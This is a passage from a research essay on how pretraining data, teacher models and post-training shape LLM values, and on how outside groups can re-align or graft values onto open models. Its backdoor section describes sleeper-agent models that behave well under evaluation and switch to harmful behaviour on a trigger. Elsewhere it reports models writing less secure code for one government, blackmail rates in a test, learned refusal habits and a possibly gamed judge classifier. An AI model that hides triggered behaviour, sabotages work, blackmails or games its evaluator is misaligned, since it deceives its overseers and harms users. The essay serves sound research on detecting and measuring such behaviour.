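But outsiders would need the developer's training recipe as well as the data to work out a model's stance. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained base models on survey questions that divide two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. They varied the share of answers that matched one group's majority from 0% to 100%. On questions that the training covered, the models exaggerated the imbalance, so if 70% of the training answers favored one group, the model favored that group more than 70% of the time. The size of the effect depended on the training methods and their order.

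The same experiments give the view some support, because models with similar final leanings could differ in how easily those leanings shifted. An intervention called Override, applied while the models were answering, changed 2% of answers from models that leaned Republican after both the first and last stages of a two-stage procedure. It changed 10% of answers from models that started out neutral and acquired the Republican lean in the last stage. The first group may have ended up with a stronger lean, which would explain some of the difference. Still, a single score for a model's current stance does not show how easily that stance will shift.

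### State media in the training text

The best evidence that a corpus can give a model a political slant is *State media control influences large language models*, which Waight, Yang and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026. They collected 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They then looked for wording that overlapped with these articles in the 189 million Chinese documents of CulturaX, a public training corpus built from web pages.

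About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, some 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so most of the scripted language reached the corpus through other websites.

To test whether such text can change a model, the researchers further pretrained three copies of Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, which had seen very little Chinese. One copy trained on scripted news, another on unscripted articles on similar topics from state-controlled media, and a third on other Chinese documents from CulturaX. All three then received the same instruction training in English. For each of 144 prompts, GPT-4o compared each copy's answer with that of a Llama 2 that had received only the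 instruction training, and chose the answer more favorable to the Chinese government.

After just 6,400 scripted articles, the retrained model gave the more favorable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two sets of documents had a weaker effect in the same direction. After 64,000 documents, the researchers asked each model in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. The model trained on general web text said it is, while the model trained on scripted news called China a democracy.

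The 80% figure measures how often an answer was more favorable, not by how much. Waight and colleagues point out that the scripted news came near the end of training, when text probably has more influence than in the middle of a huge corpus. They present the experiment as showing a plausible mechanism and say they do not know how closely it resembles commercial training.

The result suggests that political bias is not always a superficial effect of post-training, since here it came from next-token training and survived instruction tuning. But a few thousand documents were enough to shift the model, so an outsider might be able to shift it back with a few thousand others, without the original corpus.

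### Behavior that appears only under certain conditions

A model can also behave well except when it encounters a particular cue. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to be helpful during evaluation and to switch to harmful behavior in another context, for example when the instructions mentioned a certain year. Researchers call the hidden behavior a backdoor and the cue a trigger. The backdoors persisted through later safety training. Such models also pass standard safety evaluations, according to *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026).

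Hubinger and colleagues showed that a group could re-align a model, get good scores on every test and still leave an old behavior in place. They planted the behavior on purpose, so their work is not evidence that any released model contains a backdoor. In two milder known cases, R1 1776 returned to official-style refusals when researchers compressed its weights, and Qwen wrote less secure code when the prompt named the US government as the customer.

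Researchers have since developed ways to look for backdoors without the training data. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, check whether the meaning of a model's answers departs from a baseline. Their detector caught 85% of the backdoored cases with no false alarms, but they tested it on a single model already known to have a backdoor. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* looks for signs of a backdoor in a model's internal activity, and *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) claims that the trigger can be read from the fine-tuned weights. Methods that compare two versions of a model need an earlier version without the backdoor. Outsiders may not have one if the developer withheld the base model or if the backdoor dates from pretraining.

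Published data would help most when the developer is honest. If someone else had slipped poisoned documents into the developer's web corpus, outsiders could search for them. But a developer who had planted a backdoor could leave the examples that created it out of the release, and outsiders could detect the omission only by repeating the training. Open-weight models also tend to pass through several organizations, and Casper and colleagues warn that any of these organizations could introduce harmful behavior. A group that downloads a model someone else has fine-tuned would need the data from each stage of training.

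### Why developers withhold data, and what EU law requires

*Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) says that developers withhold good training data because it is expensive and time-consuming to collect, and giving it away helps competitors. It adds that some of the data may leak anyway. If a model can recite its training examples, another developer who trains on its answers may acquire them too. The paper also notes that developers already train on the output of strong competing models, a practice some may prefer not to document.

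Copyright is another obstacle. Waight and colleagues published data derived from news articles but not the articles themselves, because they do not own the rights. A company that trained on millions of copyrighted works has the same problem on a larger scale, and releasing the corpus could also help publishers sue the company. Publishing web text and user conversations could also expose personal information.

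The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models there, including open-weight ones, to publish a summary of the training content. In the template that the European Commission issued in July 2025, companies have to give the amount of data in broad ranges, name large public datasets and the most heavily used web domains, and state whether they trained on user data or on text from other AI models. The summary also covers post-training. For models that were on the EU market before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to publish one.

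These summaries might be useful for showing that a model was trained partly on output from another company's assistant. But the template does not require individual documents, example answers or scoring rubrics, so a summary will seldom explain a model's position on a moral question. A list of domains could also miss most of the text Waight and colleagues were looking for, since 88% of their matches came from outside known government and news sites.

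### Measuring a stance without the data

Without the data, a group has to rely on tests of the model's behavior, and the results depend first on the prompts. The Estonian Language Institute's benchmark for resistance to Russian propaganda shows how to vary them. The institute chose 14 categories of narrative, such as the status of Crimea and the history of NATO, according to Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026). Some questions are neutral, some contain false assumptions, and some are designed to elicit misinformation. The institute asks them in English, Estonian and Russian. A group that trains and tests only in English could miss a slant that remains in another language.

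Prompts should also be able to reveal overcorrection. *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, by Cyril Gorlla, founder of the lab CTGT, describes a suitable design. CTGT wrote 152 pairs of prompts, each with one question about a Chinese subject and one about a comparable subject elsewhere. One pair covers the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. A model that avoids both subjects is generally cautious, while one that avoids only the first is biased in China's favor. After re-alignment, the gap between how the model treats Chinese subjects and comparable ones should be close to zero. If the gap has reversed, the model now treats China more harshly than other countries, which a test that counts only pro-China answers would score as a success.

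#### What a rate of 1% means

Nous Research's test of Arete-27B found propaganda in 1% of 803 answers, or about eight. With *p̂* as the observed share, *n* as the number of answers and *z* as 1.96, a standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 8 out of 803, the interval runs from about 0.5% to 2.0%. The original model's rate was 22%, or about 177 answers, so chance cannot explain the drop. But the sample is too small to tell whether the re-aligned model produces propaganda once in 200 answers or once in 50.

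This calculation assumes that the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose the judge flags a share *s* of the answers that contain propaganda and a share *f* of those that don't. If the true rate is *x*, the judge will report a rate of

$$q = s\,x + f\,(1-x)$$

If the judge catches only half of the propaganda and never flags a clean answer, a reported rate of 1% means a true rate of 2%. If it catches all of the propaganda but wrongly flags 1% of clean answers, the true rate behind that reported 1% could be zero. The same false alarms would hardly change the result for the original model, whose reported rate of 22% would mean a true rate of about 21%. Judge error therefore matters most after re-alignment has succeeded, when few bad answers are left.

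The interval also describes the uncertainty only for questions like the 803 that Nous chose for its test. If users mostly ask about other things, or ask in another language, the rate for those users could be well outside the interval.

A group can measure judge error by having people score some of the answers. Waight and colleagues did this in their comparison of commercial models, using the majority vote of three research assistants. Correcting for the judge's mistakes barely changed their results. CTGT used four judge models, whose scores had a correlation of 0.948 with 96 human scores. A high correlation does not rule out a constant error, such as scoring every answer ten points too high, but such an error would cancel out in CTGT's matched pairs.

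Hartford probably used the same classifier to supply the training reward and to measure the final bias rates for ReAligned-Qwen3.5. If so, part of the improvement may come from the model learning what this classifier accepts. A separate judge and a sample of human ratings would show how much of it does.

#### Why repeating a short test is not enough

ANIMA, the animal welfare benchmark, had 26 questions when Brazilek and Tidmarsh ran their experiments. Asking each question many times reduces the randomness in a model's answers, but it doesn't show how the model would do on a 27th question. For *n* questions asked *k* times each, the variance of the average score is

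$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{nk}$$

Here σ<sub>b</sub>² measures how much the model's chance of passing differs between questions, and σ<sub>w</sub>² measures how much its answers to the same question vary. Only the second term shrinks when questions are repeated. In a simplified example, a model passes half the time overall, with σ<sub>b</sub>² at 0.09 and σ<sub>w</sub>² at 0.16. The table compares the correct 95% margin of error with the margin from treating every answer as a new question.

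| Times each question is asked | Total answers | Correct margin | Margin if every answer counts as a new question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | ±19 points | ±19 points |
| 10 | 260 | ±13 points | ±6 points |
| 30 | 780 | ±12 points | ±4 points |
| 100 | 2,600 | ±12 points | ±2 points |

After about ten repetitions, more runs add almost nothing, and the group needs more questions instead. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026), a study of backdoors, handles this correctly. It draws 7,680 answers from each model on 120 instructions, and its confidence intervals reflect the uncertainty over those instructions. It also pairs two models' results on each instruction when comparing them, which usually gives a more precise estimate of the difference because a hard question is often hard for both.

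### Values inherited from a teacher model

Outsiders who fine-tune a model on answers from another model, the teacher, may pass on values the teacher learned from its own unpublished training data. The answers may state the teacher's opinions, which is why Nous rejected Nemotron as a teacher. Values can also pass through unrelated text, an effect called subliminal learning.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the original experiment and extended it. They instructed a teacher model to love a certain animal, actor or politician, then had it continue sequences of numbers. They trained a student, which started as a copy of the same model, on 10,000 of these sequences. A Qwen student whose teacher loved Donald Trump then named him about 78% of the time when asked for a favorite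 politician. The rate was 0.06% for a student trained on numbers from a teacher without that instruction.

The effect was stronger for politicians than for animals. For dogs, tigers and elephants, Qwen student models became less likely to name the animal after training on numbers from a teacher model that favored it. Ministral showed almost no effect.

Subliminal learning from an instructed teacher is a form of context distillation, the technique that Khursheed and colleagues used with their constitution. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) makes this connection and uses it to recover the teacher's instructions from the number sequences alone. Its method searches for the written instructions that best predict the sequences. In 18 of 20 attempts, it produced instructions naming the teacher's favorite animal, and it sometimes worked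 even when the student had not picked up the preference. This is a good argument for publishing fine-tuning data, because people reading the numbers would see nothing unusual, and testing the student might not reveal the preference either.

Most groups use a teacher from a different model family, which lowers the risk of subliminal learning. The original study found no subliminal learning between models with different starting weights, according to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026). But Hu and colleagues cite later work in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects.

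Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, found such a transfer through answers to science and mathematics questions. They trained one version of Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of harm to people when that helped it reach a goal, and another to avoid such harm. They gave both versions the same questions and kept only the questions that both answered correctly. They then trained smaller models on the answers and tested them on workplace decisions. An 8-billion-parameter model from IBM's Granite family avoided harm 52% of the time after training on the cautious version's answers and 28% after training on the other's.

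About 2% of the tokens accounted for much of this difference. At these points, the two teachers would have chosen different words, often ordinary ones such as "how" or "rather." Leaving these tokens out of training removed 59% of the gap for the Granite student and 29% for a Qwen student. Neither having another model rewrite the answers nor later preference training eliminated the effect. With teachers based on a Mistral model, the transfer was weaker and less consistent, and the Granite student showed little of it.

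CTGT used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach finance to OpenAI's gpt-oss models and found that DeepSeek's different treatment of Chinese subjects did not transfer. On the matched pairs, DeepSeek's treatment of Chinese and comparable subjects differed by 45 points out of 100. After training, every student model's gap was within one point of what it had been before.

Readers objected that finance data was unlikely to carry political censorship. CTGT replied that it had set out to test exactly this, since many companies distill models for a narrow task. That is reasonable, but the result doesn't extend to a group that asks a teacher model for moral advice. The training set was also small. One commenter quoted CTGT's account, which lists 176 examples for one stage and 181 for another, while van der Weijden and colleagues used 10,000. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research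 shows* places the test in a debate within the Trump administration about the risks of Chinese open models. The test is evidence that a small, specialized fine-tune can be free of DeepSeek's censorship.

Other tests also gave mixed results. Liu and colleagues found that student models acquired their teachers' leanings on survey questions from data that contained no such questions. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* reports that Olmo 3 32B, asked casually who it worked for, named OpenAI in seven of eight answers after training on GPT-4o's responses. It named Anthropic just as often after training on Claude Sonnet 4's. Training on responses from three other models, including DeepSeek-V3, had little effect.

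Nobody can yet predict which traits will pass from a given teacher to a given student. So besides testing the teacher, a group can train a second student on a different teacher's answers to the same prompts, then compare the two students. This doesn't require access to the developer's original data.

### The reply that behavior can be tested

Critics of this view can reply that users encounter a model's behavior, and outsiders can test that behavior whatever its source. If the model gives the right advice about the father with dementia, and still does when the wording, language and family change, it matters little which documents it learned this from.

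Much of the evidence for hidden influences also came from tests that anyone could run. Waight and colleagues asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and in English, without access to any company's data. Human raters found GPT-3.5's Chinese answers about China more favorable to the Chinese government than its English answers 75% of the time. Tang and Yen discovered the inherited attitude to harm by giving the student models decisions to make. Even a group that had read every training document would need to test the model, because a model can exaggerate the opinions in its data.

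Supporters of publishing training data can answer that tests cover only the conditions someone thought of. Nobody would normally check whether a model writes worse code for one country's government, but a group that found such examples in the training data would know to test for this. How much this matters depends on the use. A hobbyist who misses a rare lapse can retrain the model after finding it, while a hospital might learn of the lapse only after a patient has been harmed.

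A group without the data can reduce the risk by testing more widely than its stance seems to require. It can vary the language, the stated customer and the date in the prompt, give the model tools and a long task, and test the compressed copy that users will download. These tests would not reliably reveal a deliberately hidden trigger, but neither would publishing the data if the person who hid the trigger also chose what to publish.

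## Starting from the base model or the instruction-tuned model

An outside group can rarely get a developer's training data, but it can often choose whether to train the developer's base model or its instruction-tuned model. The instruction-tuned model is already a working assistant, so the group only has to change the values the model expresses. Starting from the base model lets the group teach its values before any assistant training, but the group then has to do that training itself.

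| | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Material on the group's values, plus tens of thousands to millions of general instruction examples | Material on the group's values, sometimes only a few thousand examples |
| Skills | The group has to build the assistant's skills | The developer's skills are there at the start, but further training can damage them |
| Values inherited | Those of the pretraining and midtraining text, and of any instruction data the group borrows | Those of all the developer's training |
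| Character | The group can set it from the start | The group has to override an existing one |

### The cost of building an assistant

For anyone starting from a small base model, matching the quality of the developer's own assistant is a much bigger obstacle than computing power. Bhatia and colleagues turned four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters into assistants, using four or eight high-end graphics processors and two public datasets of about 47,000 and 256,000 training examples.

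Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, trained the base version of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on 200,000 examples of chat, science and programming. The resulting assistant averaged 38 out of 100 on tests of knowledge, science, instruction following and tool use. Alibaba's own assistant, built from the same base model, averaged about 81 on what appear to be the same tests. The loss was uneven, as their assistant still solved 82% of a set of grade-school math problems. Still, few groups would accept such a loss just to change a model's values.

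Developers can find fine-tuning difficult too. The American startup Arcee AI spent about $20 million training the base model for its Trinity-Large-Thinking, then had to cut a later round of fine-tuning short because it had too little computing time, according to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*.

Starting from the instruction-tuned model avoids this work, but further training can easily damage the model's skills. *Shadow-FT* (Wu, Yang et al., 2025) reports that training an instruction-tuned model directly often improves it only slightly and sometimes makes it worse.

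### Which base models are available, and how pure they are

Meta, Google, Alibaba, Mistral AI, DeepSeek and Ai2 have released base versions of at least some of their models, and Arcee publishes base versions of its Trinity models. Availability can differ by size. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 3 has a base version at 14 billion parameters but not at 32 billion. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025 only as finished assistants, so anyone who re-aligns them has to start from a model that OpenAI has already post-trained.

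A checkpoint labeled "base" may already have been trained on some assistant-like material, since Ai2 and the K2-Horizon team both put such material into midtraining. An assistant's habits may also get into a base model through text written by other AI models. Such text made up more than 8 trillion of Trinity Large's 17 trillion training tokens, including 6.5 trillion tokens of rewritten web text. The models that rewrote the web pages may have passed on some of their phrasing and emphasis, and perhaps some of their opinions, even though the pages are not questions and answers.

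A group can roughly gauge how much assistant training a base model has absorbed by asking it plain questions without chat formatting. If the model often refuses, adds an assistant's disclaimers or calls itself ChatGPT, it has probably seen many assistant conversations.

### What a base model already contains

Even a base model with no assistant data in it has habits that a group may not want. For example, assistants' tendency to agree with users who state a wrong answer doesn't come only from the training that taught them to please people. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The researchers stated a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question and measured how much each attention head, a component that carries information between tokens, pushed the model toward that answer.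 The ten strongest heads had an average effect of 0.118 in one version and 0.117 in the other, so a group that starts from this base model will still have to train the habit out.

The effect of assistant training on moral distinctions varies by developer. In the seven pairs of models that Yu and colleagues studied, assistant training made Llama 3.1 8B separate posts about care from other posts more clearly, and made Mistral 7B do the same for posts about sanctity. In Qwen 2.5 7B, all five moral themes became less distinct.

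Yu and colleagues also pushed each model's internal activity toward a moral theme and measured how far its answers to a moral questionnaire moved. The base versions of Qwen were two to four times as responsive as the instruction-tuned ones. For the Llama model and Mistral, the instruction-tuned version was more responsive than the base version, about 3.5 times as much for Llama and 20 times for Mistral. Pushing on a model's activity differs from fine-tuning it, but these results suggest that the version whose values are easier to move may differ between model families.

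Instruction tuning also shifts models' choices in different directions. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) uses scenarios in which a cultural norm conflicts with a personal preference. In one, a guest at a meal in India can wait for the host, as custom requires, or start while the food is hot. Instruction tuning made Llama much more likely to allow the preference and Qwen slightly more likely, but it made DeepSeek and Mistral follow the norm more often. Because starting from a base model doesn't avoid the same slant in every case, a group should test both versions of the model it plans to use.

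### How instruction data sets the values of a base model

*Value Drifts*, by Bhatia and colleagues, is the most detailed study of how a base model acquires a stance as it becomes an assistant. They used Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion. They trained each model on its instruction data three times over, saving copies along the way and measuring the stance of each copy.

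They report two quantities. Drift magnitude is the change in the average probability of a stance *s* on topic *T* between the start and end of a training phase:

$$M_s = v_{\text{end}}(T)_s - v_{\text{start}}(T)_s$$

Drift time is the share of the training phase that passes before this probability enters the 95% confidence interval of its eventual peak or low point. A drift time of 0.5 means the model took half the phase to reach that interval.

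Training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's neutral responses on immigration by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. That is 9% of training, or about 540 updates of 128 examples each (69,000 examples in total). The researchers saved a copy only every 500 updates, so most of the change may have come earlier. Training on Alpaca raised neutral responses by only 0.01 and made the model more supportive instead.

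To find out why, Bhatia and colleagues searched both datasets for examples that resembled their test questions and classified the stance of each. In WildChat, 72.3% were neutral, while in Alpaca, 67% were supportive. They then examined 500 of the neutral WildChat examples and found that 62% were refusals and only 38% gave a balanced discussion. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, which often declined to take sides, and a base model trained on them learned to do the same while learning to follow instructions.

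A model built from the base model therefore takes on the values of whatever instruction data the group borrows. Suppose a group uses documents to teach a base model that other road users count as much as the family, then trains it on WildChat to make it an assistant. When asked about the father with dementia, the model might decline to recommend anything. The group can reduce this risk by searching the borrowed data as Bhatia and colleagues did, then removing or rewriting the examples that conflict with its principles, but only for topics it thinks to search for.

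#### When preference training changes a stance

After SFT, Bhatia and colleagues tested three preference optimization methods on two popular datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, each with about 61,000 pairs of answers. The methods were DPO; PPO, an older form of reinforcement learning that uses a separate reward model; and SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. On abortion, immigration and climate change, most stance probabilities moved by less than 0.2 after training on UltraFeedback. The largest change was a 0.27 rise in support for climate action after SimPO.

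The researchers attribute this stability to the data. In most pairs, the chosen and rejected answers took nearly the same position and differed in length, tone or style. To test this, they had a larger Qwen model write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They trained models to prefer the supporting answers in one experiment and the opposing answers in another. The table shows how much the preferred stance rose in the smaller Llama model after its SFT on WildChat.

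| Method | Immigration, support preferred | Immigration, opposition preferred | Abortion, support preferred | Abortion, opposition preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 | +0.84 | +0.90 |
| SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 | +0.43 | 0.00 |

DPO changed the model's stance a great deal when the paired answers took different stances. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO easily strengthens a stance the model already leans toward but only partly produces the opposite one. The immigration figures fit this conclusion, but on abortion DPO moved a mostly neutral model almost entirely to whichever side it was trained toward.

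The comparison between methods is less certain. The researchers used a learning rate for DPO 20 times as high as for the other two methods, and the learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. They attribute the differences in results to the methods' formulas, but some of the difference may come from the learning rate. PPO was also not always so weak. Starting from a model trained on Alpaca, it lowered support for immigration by 0.35 and raised opposition by 0.37. The paper prints identical drift magnitudes for Llama and Qwen in this case, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

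A group that prefers to start from the instruction-tuned model can still change the stance the model acquired in SFT by training it on preference pairs, provided the answers in each pair differ in the values they express.

### Training the base model and adding the change to the assistant

A group can also combine the two starting points. It trains the base model on its documents, records how much each weight changed, and adds those changes to the corresponding weights of the released assistant. Nutter and colleagues call this grafting. With Δ as the change from document training and α as its strength, the result is

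$$\theta_{\text{graft}}=\theta_{\text{instruct}}+\alpha\Delta=\theta_{\text{base}}+(\theta_{\text{instruct}}-\theta_{\text{base}})+\alpha\Delta$$

The part in parentheses is the total change the developer's post-training made to the weights. At a strength of 1, the formula adds the weight changes from the group's training and the developer's training to the same base model, as if the two had not interacted.

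The table applies it to three invented weights.

| Weight | Base model | Released assistant | Developer's change | Base model after documents | Group's change | Grafted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.508 | +0.008 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.508 |
| B | −0.300 | −0.300 | 0.000 | −0.296 | +0.004 | −0.296 |
| C | 0.200 | 0.203 | +0.003 | 0.198 | −0.002 | 0.201 |

Weight A keeps the developer's change, weight B takes on the group's, and at weight C the two changes are in opposite directions and mostly cancel out. Grafting should therefore work best when document training and assistant training mostly change different weights. The changes are also small. Wu and colleagues found that the weights of the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B differ by less than 2% on average.

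#### Where the method came from

Researchers first used this arithmetic to transfer skills. *GIFT* (2026), by Ruan, Du and colleagues, traces it to two methods from 2024, RE-Adapt and Chat Vector. Both subtract the base weights from the assistant's weights and add the difference to a base model that has had further training on a new subject or language. This lets developers give a chatbot in a less common language an assistant's skills without collecting a full set of instructions in that language. Shadow-FT instead trains the base model on a task and adds the resulting weight change to the assistant. Ruan and colleagues' method also trains the base model, but weights each token by the assistant's confidence in it, so that the change fits the assistant better when the two are merged.

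A group can also build its own assistant and blend it with the developer's. *Soro* (2026), which describes a chatbot for Tajik, did its own instruction tuning, then averaged the resulting weights with those of Google's Gemma 3 assistant. It tested blends in which Google's model made up 5% to 90% of the total.

*Improving Instruct Models for Free* (2025) gives outsiders a way to scale down the developer's change. It adds λ times that change to the base weights, with λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0.5, weight A in the example would be 0.504. In principle, a group could use this to weaken a stance that came from post-training, but doing so would also weaken the rest of the assistant training.

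#### What grafting preserves

Nutter and colleagues tested grafting on four behaviors, including concern for animal welfare, with documents such as news articles and evaluation reports that describe an AI behaving that way. They trained one LoRA adapter on the base version of Qwen3-14B and another on the finished assistant. They scored each model's answers to 200 prompts using six yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer showed the behavior and whether it went beyond what an ordinary assistant would say. They also measured two kinds of side effect.

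Training documents of this kind often mention invented companies and people, which may lead the model to treat other fictional things as real. The original assistant gave a 3% probability that Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, is real. The probability rose to 53% after the assistant was trained directly on the documents, and to 18% after grafting. For Harry Potter, it rose from 1% to 55% with direct training and to 25% with grafting.

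The other is a loss of consistent preferences, which matters more for values. The researchers asked each model to choose between pairs drawn from a list of 500 items, fitted a model of its preferences, and calculated

$$\text{decisiveness}=\mathbb{E}\big[\,|2P(x\succ y)-1|\,\big]$$

Here *P* is the probability that the model prefers *x* to *y*. A pair with a probability of 0.9 contributes 0.8, and a pair contributes 0 if the model chooses at random. The table shows averages over the four behaviors, out of 100.

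| Model | Version | Trained behavior | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Released assistant | 24.5 | 65.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | Documents on the assistant | 60.9 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | Grafted | 53.6 | 44.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Released assistant | 27.2 | 84.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Documents on the assistant | 74.6 | 41.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Grafted | 42.5 | 73.3 |

Grafting did less damage, but it also produced less of the intended behavior, especially in Llama, so it may have done less harm because the change was weaker. In a separate experiment with false facts, the researchers compared the grafted model with an early copy of the directly trained one that held the false beliefs about as strongly. The grafted model still had a decisiveness of 60.1, compared with 33.1 for the early copy, and scored about 12 points higher on general ability. So at least in that case, the benefit did not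 come from weaker training.

The results for Olmo 3 show that the difference arises between the end of midtraining and the end of SFT. Nutter and colleagues trained separate adapters on the 32-billion-parameter model after midtraining, after SFT, after DPO and at the end of training, then added each one to the final instruct model. That model's decisiveness was 61.3 without an adapter, 63.4 with the adapter trained after midtraining, and between 31.9 and 44.2 with those trained at later stages. The midtraining checkpoint was a much better place to train the adapter than any later one, even though the midtraining data included instructions.

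#### Documents transfer more easily than conversations

Grafting worked less well with chat data. Nutter and colleagues trained models on conversations containing bad medical advice, which earlier research had found can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. After they trained the Qwen assistant directly, 15% of its test answers showed this effect. When they trained the base model on the same conversations and grafted the change, the rate was 0.13%, rising to 15.8% when they tripled the strength of the graft.

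A finding about a different model, Google's Gemma 2 9B, may help explain this. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compared the internal activity of the model's base and instruction-tuned versions. The two were similar when reading web text, but their later layers differed much more when they were given instructions. If this is also true of Qwen, a change learned from documents should suit both versions, while one learned from conversations would fit the instruction-tuned version less well. A group grafting a stance taught through questions and answers should expect to test several strengths for the graft.

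Grafting also requires both the base and instruction-tuned versions of the model, so it is not possible with gpt-oss. Because grafting keeps all of the developer's post-training, any slant from that training will probably remain on questions that the group's documents don't affect.

### A direct comparison on animal welfare

Nutter and colleagues also ran the closest thing to a direct comparison of the starting points on a value. They used documents about concern for animals and the base version of Qwen3-14B, and did all the assistant training themselves. They trained one model on the documents and then on the 200,000 instruction examples, and another in the reverse order. A third was grafted, and a control had the same assistant training but ordinary web text in place of the documents. This time the researchers updated all the weights instead of using LoRA. The scores are averages of two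 runs.

| Training | Animal welfare behavior | General ability | Grade-school math | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No animal documents | 29 | 38 | 82 | 18 |
| Documents, then assistant training | 46 | 39 | 92 | 16 |
| Assistant training, then documents | 66 | 38 | 3 | 11 |
| Documents on the base model, grafted | 72 | 42 | 65 | 14 |

Teaching concern for animals to the base model first did almost no damage, and the model still showed more of it than the control after training on 200,000 unrelated examples. Teaching it to the instruction-tuned model had a much stronger effect but nearly destroyed the model's ability to do simple math. Lower learning rates prevented some of this loss, but only by weakening the trained behavior too.

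Other projects may not see the same collapse in math. When the researchers used LoRA to train Alibaba's assistant on the documents, its average general-ability score fell only from 80.7 to 75.1. The assistant the researchers built themselves may have been more fragile because it had much less post-training.

A higher behavior score is not necessarily better, either. Answers score higher when they go beyond those of a typical assistant, so a model that brings up animals unnecessarily could outscore one that mentions them only when they matter. The documents came from a project that builds models with hidden quirks for safety research, which aimed for a noticeable behavior rather than good moral judgment. The test therefore measures how strongly each procedure changed the model, not which produced better answers to moral questions.

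### Whether training order explains the conflicting results on documents

In *Alignment Pretraining*, the effect of Geodesic's documents largely survived assistant training, while most of the advantage from Brazilek and Tidmarsh's animal documents soon disappeared. Training order may explain the difference, since Geodesic used its documents before any assistant training and Brazilek and Tidmarsh gave theirs to a finished assistant. Assistant training might build on a value already in the base model, whereas a value added afterward might be shallow and easily weakened by the next round of training.

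The animal welfare comparison gives this some support, because part of the effect survived when training on the documents came before instruction training. But Nutter and colleagues did not give the model trained on the documents last any further instruction training, so they did not test whether its stronger effect would have faded faster.

Other evidence suggests that training order is not the whole explanation. Nutter and colleagues examined a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model that Cho and colleagues had trained on constitutional documents before its assistant training. Cho and colleagues reported that before SFT, the model never committed blackmail in a standard test, while a control model did so 19% of the time. After SFT, Nutter and colleagues measured rates of 31.5% for the model trained on the documents and 37% for the control, a difference that could be due to chance with 400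 samples per model. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 32.5% and 45%. This difference was clearer, but most of the documents' benefit was still gone, even though the model had trained on them first.

When the researchers grafted the effect of the same documents onto the control model after its post-training, blackmail fell to 1.2% after SFT and 0.2% after reinforcement learning. The documents' effect was therefore compatible with a finished assistant, and the problem was that SFT had eroded it. A group that plans no further training may get better results by adding the value last, the opposite of what the training-order explanation suggests.

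The two original studies differed in more than order. Even in the version that added documents to a finished base model, Geodesic used about 500 million tokens of them, roughly 100 times as many as Brazilek and Tidmarsh. Geodesic also tested its models with two-option questions that resembled the documents, while ANIMA requires written answers. The results conflict less than they seem to, because assistant training also weakened the effect in that Geodesic version, and part of the animal documents' effect survived. Order may well matter, but the amount of data could explain just as much of the difference.

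### The experiment that would settle it

Nobody has compared the starting points on a contested moral stance while keeping everything else the same. A suitable experiment would use one base model, one set of value documents and one set of instruction data, and train four versions:

1. The base model trains on the documents, then on the instruction data.
2. The base model trains on the instruction data, then on the documents.
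3. The base model trains on the documents, and the researchers graft the change onto a copy trained only on the instruction data.
4. The base model trains on neutral documents of the same length and style, then on the instruction data.

All four would then go through the same round of unrelated fine-tuning, with tests before and after. This would separate the strength of a value from its persistence, which the existing studies do not do. The researchers should repeat the experiment with instruction data that leans a different way, since WildChat and Alpaca could produce different results from the same documents. They should also train the developer's own assistant directly on the documents, because most groups would start there.

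The tests should include scenarios in which values conflict, as well as general questions about values. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, gave ten assistants a standard values questionnaire and then scenarios that set two values against each other, such as security and independence. In the scenarios, all ten gave more relative weight to tradition and to the welfare of people close to them than in the questionnaire, and nine gave less to conformity. A group that used only a questionnaire could pick the wrong starting point for a model meant to give advice.

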